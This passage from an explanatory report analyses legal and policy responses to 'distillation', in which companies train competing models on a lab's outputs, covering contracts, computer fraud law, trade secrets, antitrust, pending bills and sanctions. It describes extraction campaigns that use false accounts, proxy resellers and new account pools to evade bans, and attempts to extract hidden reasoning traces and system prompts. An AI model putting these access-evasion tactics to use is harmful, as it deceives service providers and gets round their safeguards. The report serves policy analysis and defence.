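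A distiller could argue that federal copyright law overrides these promises. State law governs contracts, and a rule called preemption blocks state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Preemption can apply even to text that copyright doesn't protect. A lab could therefore lose its copyright claim because a machine wrote the answers, then lose its contract claim because it is too similar to a copyright claim.

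The social network X sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, for scraping posts by X's users. In 2024, a federal judge in California found that X was using standard terms to create a "private copyright system" over posts it didn't own. The companies settled in 2025 before any appeal. Anthropic also uses standard terms to control text in which it claims no rights.

Other authorities favour the labs. The law professor Guy Rub reviewed four decades of decisions in 2017 and found that courts usually don't hold contract claims preempted. Most courts reason that copyright binds everyone, while a contract claim requires proof that the defendant made a promise. Variant adds that the main cases in which contract claims failed involved free public websites, whereas API customers pay for access. A contract negotiated between two companies is even more likely to be enforced.

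A pending dispute may show how courts treat such contracts. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that the legal database company Fastcase has accused Alexi, which licensed its data, of using the data to train and run a competing AI research service. Alexi has denied any breach. A win for Fastcase would help labs less against ordinary API customers, because its claim concerns a database and a specific licence.

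If Anthropic sued a distiller for breach of contract, it would also have to contradict its own position in another case. When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its site, Anthropic argued that Reddit's contract claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026, a federal judge rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic has raised it again. Anthropic is free to argue the opposite against a distiller, but the distiller could quote Anthropic's arguments from the Reddit case.

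Even enforceable terms of service bind only the people who accepted them. If a customer posts Claude's answers on a website, another company can train on them without having accepted Anthropic's terms. SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, could argue that it never accepted the terms either. Anthropic might have a good claim against the seller, but to hold SenseTime liable it would need to show that the two had acted together.

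### False accounts and computer fraud

Labs have a stronger contract claim when a distiller lied to get access. Anthropic's terms require accurate account information and prohibit sharing credentials, reselling access without approval and bypassing its protections. These rules concern a customer's behaviour and have little to do with copying, so copyright law is less likely to preempt a claim based on them.

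The lab must still prove a loss caused by the false access. In the Bright Data case, the judge accepted that X's terms bound the company but dismissed the contract claim because the only loss X had properly described came from copying and selling posts.

A lab might do better if distillers had shared flat-rate subscriptions, as the American security agencies say they do. Suppose 1,000 accounts each pay $200 a month and use answers that would cost $2,000 through the API. The lab could argue that the deception cost it the difference:

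$$1{,}000 \times (\$2{,}000 - \$200) = \$1.8 \text{ million a month}$$

This argument wouldn't help a lab against a distiller that paid the full API price through false accounts, because the lab would have received its normal fee. Its real complaint would be about the competing model.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits using a computer without authorisation, so it also depends on how someone gained access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing access they are entitled to. A customer who opens an account honestly and sells its transcripts may breach the provider's terms, but probably doesn't commit computer fraud.

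In scraping cases, courts have accepted that returning after losing permission, including through fake accounts, can be unauthorised access. Alibaba allegedly returned after a ban by moving its traffic to a new pool of accounts. Anthropic would have to prove that the same company was behind both pools, which is one reason its work on linking accounts matters legally.

A private claim under the Act also requires at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion, and Anthropic could easily spend more than $5,000 investigating a single campaign. Other courts count only harm to the computer systems, and some companies have lost for this reason even after proving unauthorised access. An API that answers millions of extra requests without slowing down may have suffered no such harm.

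### Trade secrets and unfair competition

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab suing a distiller would have to identify the secret and show that the distiller obtained it by improper means, such as misrepresentation. Using false accounts could count as improper means, but identifying a secret is harder because the lab sells its model's answers to anyone who pays.

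The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look them up one at a time. A federal appeals court held that the full collection could still be a trade secret and that taking it this way could be improper. A lab could compare this to extracting a model's abilities through millions of ordinary requests.

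The comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's competitor copied a large part of a database Compulife already had. Claude's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the distiller never sees the weights or training methods that Anthropic keeps secret. No court has held that a large collection of a model's answers can be treated as equivalent to those secrets.

Hidden reasoning traces may be a better candidate for trade secret protection than ordinary answers. A lab encrypts them, doesn't sell them and blocks attempts to extract them, which would help prove that it treats them as secret. In a related case already in court, OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accuses its competitor Doximity of using false medical credentials to extract its system prompts, the hidden instructions that guide its model. A win for OpenEvidence would help labs, though a page of instructions written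 by employees is easier to identify as a secret than the reasoning in millions of traces.

An honest customer would have a good defence to a trade secret claim, because the law generally allows people to study a product they acquired fairly. Most courts nevertheless enforce contracts that prohibit reverse engineering. A distiller who used false accounts probably couldn't use the trade secret defence.

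State law also offers broader claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly gaining at someone else's expense. Preemption is again a problem if the claim alleges only copying. A court dismissed an unjust enrichment claim against Meta in 2023 because the authors had complained only that Meta copied their books. Reddit's claims against Anthropic, which included unfair competition, survived the argument over federal jurisdiction because Reddit also alleged that Anthropic had bypassed safeguards and misrepresented its conduct. The same reasoning would help Anthropic against a company that used false accounts.

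Another old claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's property, including servers. It works best when automated requests have overloaded a website. A distiller's requests use computing capacity that the lab has offered for sale, so the lab would have difficulty showing interference.

### Whether the bans themselves break competition law

Labs' terms could also cause them problems under competition law. A company can generally refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts look more closely when it sells only to buyers who promise not to compete. Henderson and Lemley think competition law could make some of these promises unenforceable.

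The most relevant case is *Crowder v. LinkedIn*. The plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn had offered potential competitors access to its API only if they promised not to build competing products. In March 2024, a federal judge allowed monopolisation claims to proceed on that basis, but said the agreements themselves might not contain such a promise. No court has decided whether such conditions are unlawful.

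A distiller would have to show that a lab's ban on distillation harmed competition across the market and that this harm outweighed the ban's benefits. That would be difficult if only Anthropic had such a rule, because developers could use another lab's model. The argument is stronger when OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have similar rules, since a start-up then has few closed models to learn from. But similar terms don't prove that the companies agreed on them, and developers can turn to open-weight models. A lab could also argue that the ban encourages investment by stopping competitors from using its research at little cost.

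Competition law is unlikely to help someone who opened false accounts. Even if a court struck down a lab's ban on using its models' outputs to train competing models, the lab could still require customers to identify themselves honestly.

The law can also slow the labs' joint defences. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 report that labs were sharing little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The article says courts would probably accept narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts and extraction methods, but predicts that cautious company lawyers will limit them without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress added legal protection the following year. The author's organisation has asked the agencies for similar guidance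 on distillation.

### Whom a lab could profitably sue

Whether a lawsuit is worthwhile depends on the chance of winning, the damages and how much the lab could collect. With invented figures, the expected recovery might look like this:

| Defendant | Chance of winning | Damages | Share the lab could collect | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab that used false accounts | 70% | $100 million | 5% | $3.5 million |
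| Proxy reseller with some American assets | 70% | $10 million | 80% | $5.6 million |
| American start-up with an honest account | 20% | $100 million | 90% | $18 million |

If each case cost $10 million, only the lawsuit against the American start-up would be financially worthwhile, even though the start-up behaved best. That lawsuit would also be risky, because if the court ruled that the ban on training was unenforceable, every other customer would learn that they could ignore it. An untested ban may still deter some of them.

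The figure for the Chinese lab is low because of what Variant calls "a right without a remedy". An American court could rule for Anthropic, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to make the lab pay. A reseller might be a better target if it had staff, servers or bank accounts in the United States. The damages might be small, but a court order could close a service that several distillers used, and the evidence could show who its customers were.

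American companies can also distil a Chinese open-weight model that its developer trained partly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's claims against these companies would be very weak, because they would not have agreed to its terms or used its servers. Variant therefore expects labs to seek national security rules that keep American companies from using such models.

### What Washington has done

The US government can reach foreign companies in ways that a private lawsuit can't, for example by blocking their property or restricting their trade with American companies. Its actions against distillation in 2026 have mostly been warnings and proposals:

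| Date | Action | Immediate legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Two House members introduce H.R. 8283 | None |
| April 22 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it | None until it becomes law |
| April 23 | The White House issues NSTM-4 | No penalties |
| April 24 | The State Department reportedly tells diplomats to warn other governments | No penalties |
| September 8 | The NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory | No penalties |
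| October 22 | News of the AI Cyber Defense Act | None until it becomes law |
| November 20 | The chairmen of two House committees publish their report | None |

In the memorandum NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American labs and developing best practices with them. The administration promises only to "explore a range of measures" for punishing such copying.

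The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, goes further. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar sponsored the bill, which would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had conducted "model extraction attacks" and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would report to Congress 30 days later and update its findings annually for three years. FDD Action, which supports the bill, says in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the names would appear on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

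Officials would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List. The president could also block its property, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a company might stop copying to avoid threatened sanctions. It also values the required findings on how much each lab depends on distillation, because the public record doesn't yet establish this. The public would learn more from them if the government explained its evidence as well as its conclusions.

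The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an independent bill tracker, shows that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, with votes in the full House and Senate still pending. Accounts of the bill's progress differ because the official text from April 15 predates the committee vote and records only the bill's referral. Members could also attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

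One objection to the bill is that it defines the offence unclearly. Its opening section describes the threat as the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities" and gives weights and architectures as examples, but someone who distills a model from its outputs gets neither. If "unauthorized" means contrary to a provider's terms, a private company could change which foreign customers risk sanctions by rewriting those terms. Henderson and Lemley had argued before the bill that laws, rather than companies acting by "private fiat", should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. A definition based on false identities, stolen credentials and evading bans would avoid most of this problem.

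Industry groups have also objected to the cost of compliance. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were connected to a listed company. Blocking sanctions could create legal problems for American businesses that have built products on a sanctioned developer's open-weight model, even if they downloaded it years earlier under a permissive licence.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder bill that Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October, would tell NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models improve. A good definition could be useful beyond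 this bill, because labs, Congress and the security agencies have used the term for very different behaviour.

The November report by the House chairmen covers the wider use of Chinese models, with distillation as one part. The House Homeland Security Committee makes recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. About five pages cover information and defences, and only about one covers imposing costs. The report's main historical comparison is with the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about their products in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove them from American networks. That comparison explains the chairmen's urgency about adoption, but it is little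 help in working out how to stop a company from collecting a model's answers.

### Sanctions so far

By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, and the House chairmen were still recommending penalties a month later. Zhipu's case offers some evidence of what a listing would achieve. The department listed the company in January 2025 for other reasons, but Zhipu allegedly ran a campaign against Claude more than a year later and went on to publish GLM-5.3.

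A listing can make chips harder to obtain, but a company that already uses false names to buy Claude's answers can keep doing so. Blocking sanctions would also restrict payments, hosting and licensing, which would hurt a developer that wanted American customers. Proxy resellers could still hide who was paying for access.

Sanctions could also prompt the countermeasures that China's Ministry of Commerce threatened in September. These could hurt American companies that had no part in the dispute, which gives the administration a reason to hesitate. The risk of retaliation also makes sanctions a weaker threat, because Chinese labs may doubt that the president will impose them.

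### Money, access and conduct

No lab is known to have recovered any money from a distiller. Labs have cut off access without going to court because their terms let them close accounts, which is probably the terms' most useful effect so far.

There is little sign that official warnings changed Chinese labs' behaviour. Alibaba's campaign against Claude continued for six weeks after NSTM-4, according to the dates in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The State Department's April warnings named DeepSeek and Moonshot. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek's campaign in July was about 80 times as large as the one reported in February, and Moonshot's grew almost sevenfold. Better detection and the custom requests that both companies relayed from their customers may each explain part of the increase.

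The labs' terms of service have had more influence on people willing to obey them, such as the Stanford team behind Alpaca. According to Sequoia, these people also include American developers who build on Chinese models instead. If Sequoia is right, the law has held back some of the labs' smaller American competitors more than the companies that worry the labs most.

Record companies had a similar experience with file-sharing. They shut down Napster and won against Grokster in the Supreme Court, but illegal copying kept growing. Distillation is easier to control in one way, because each new answer has to come from the lab's own servers and the lab can refuse to give it. A record company can't recall a song already on people's computers.

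This helps explain why labs have relied on technical defences, as Henderson and Lemley recommended in 2024. No legal measure has produced a result comparable to the fall in extracted reasoning that Anthropic reported in October. These defences could also make a future lawsuit easier to win. A ban shows that a distiller had lost permission, encryption shows that the lab tried to keep its model's reasoning secret, and records that link false accounts help identify the company to sue.
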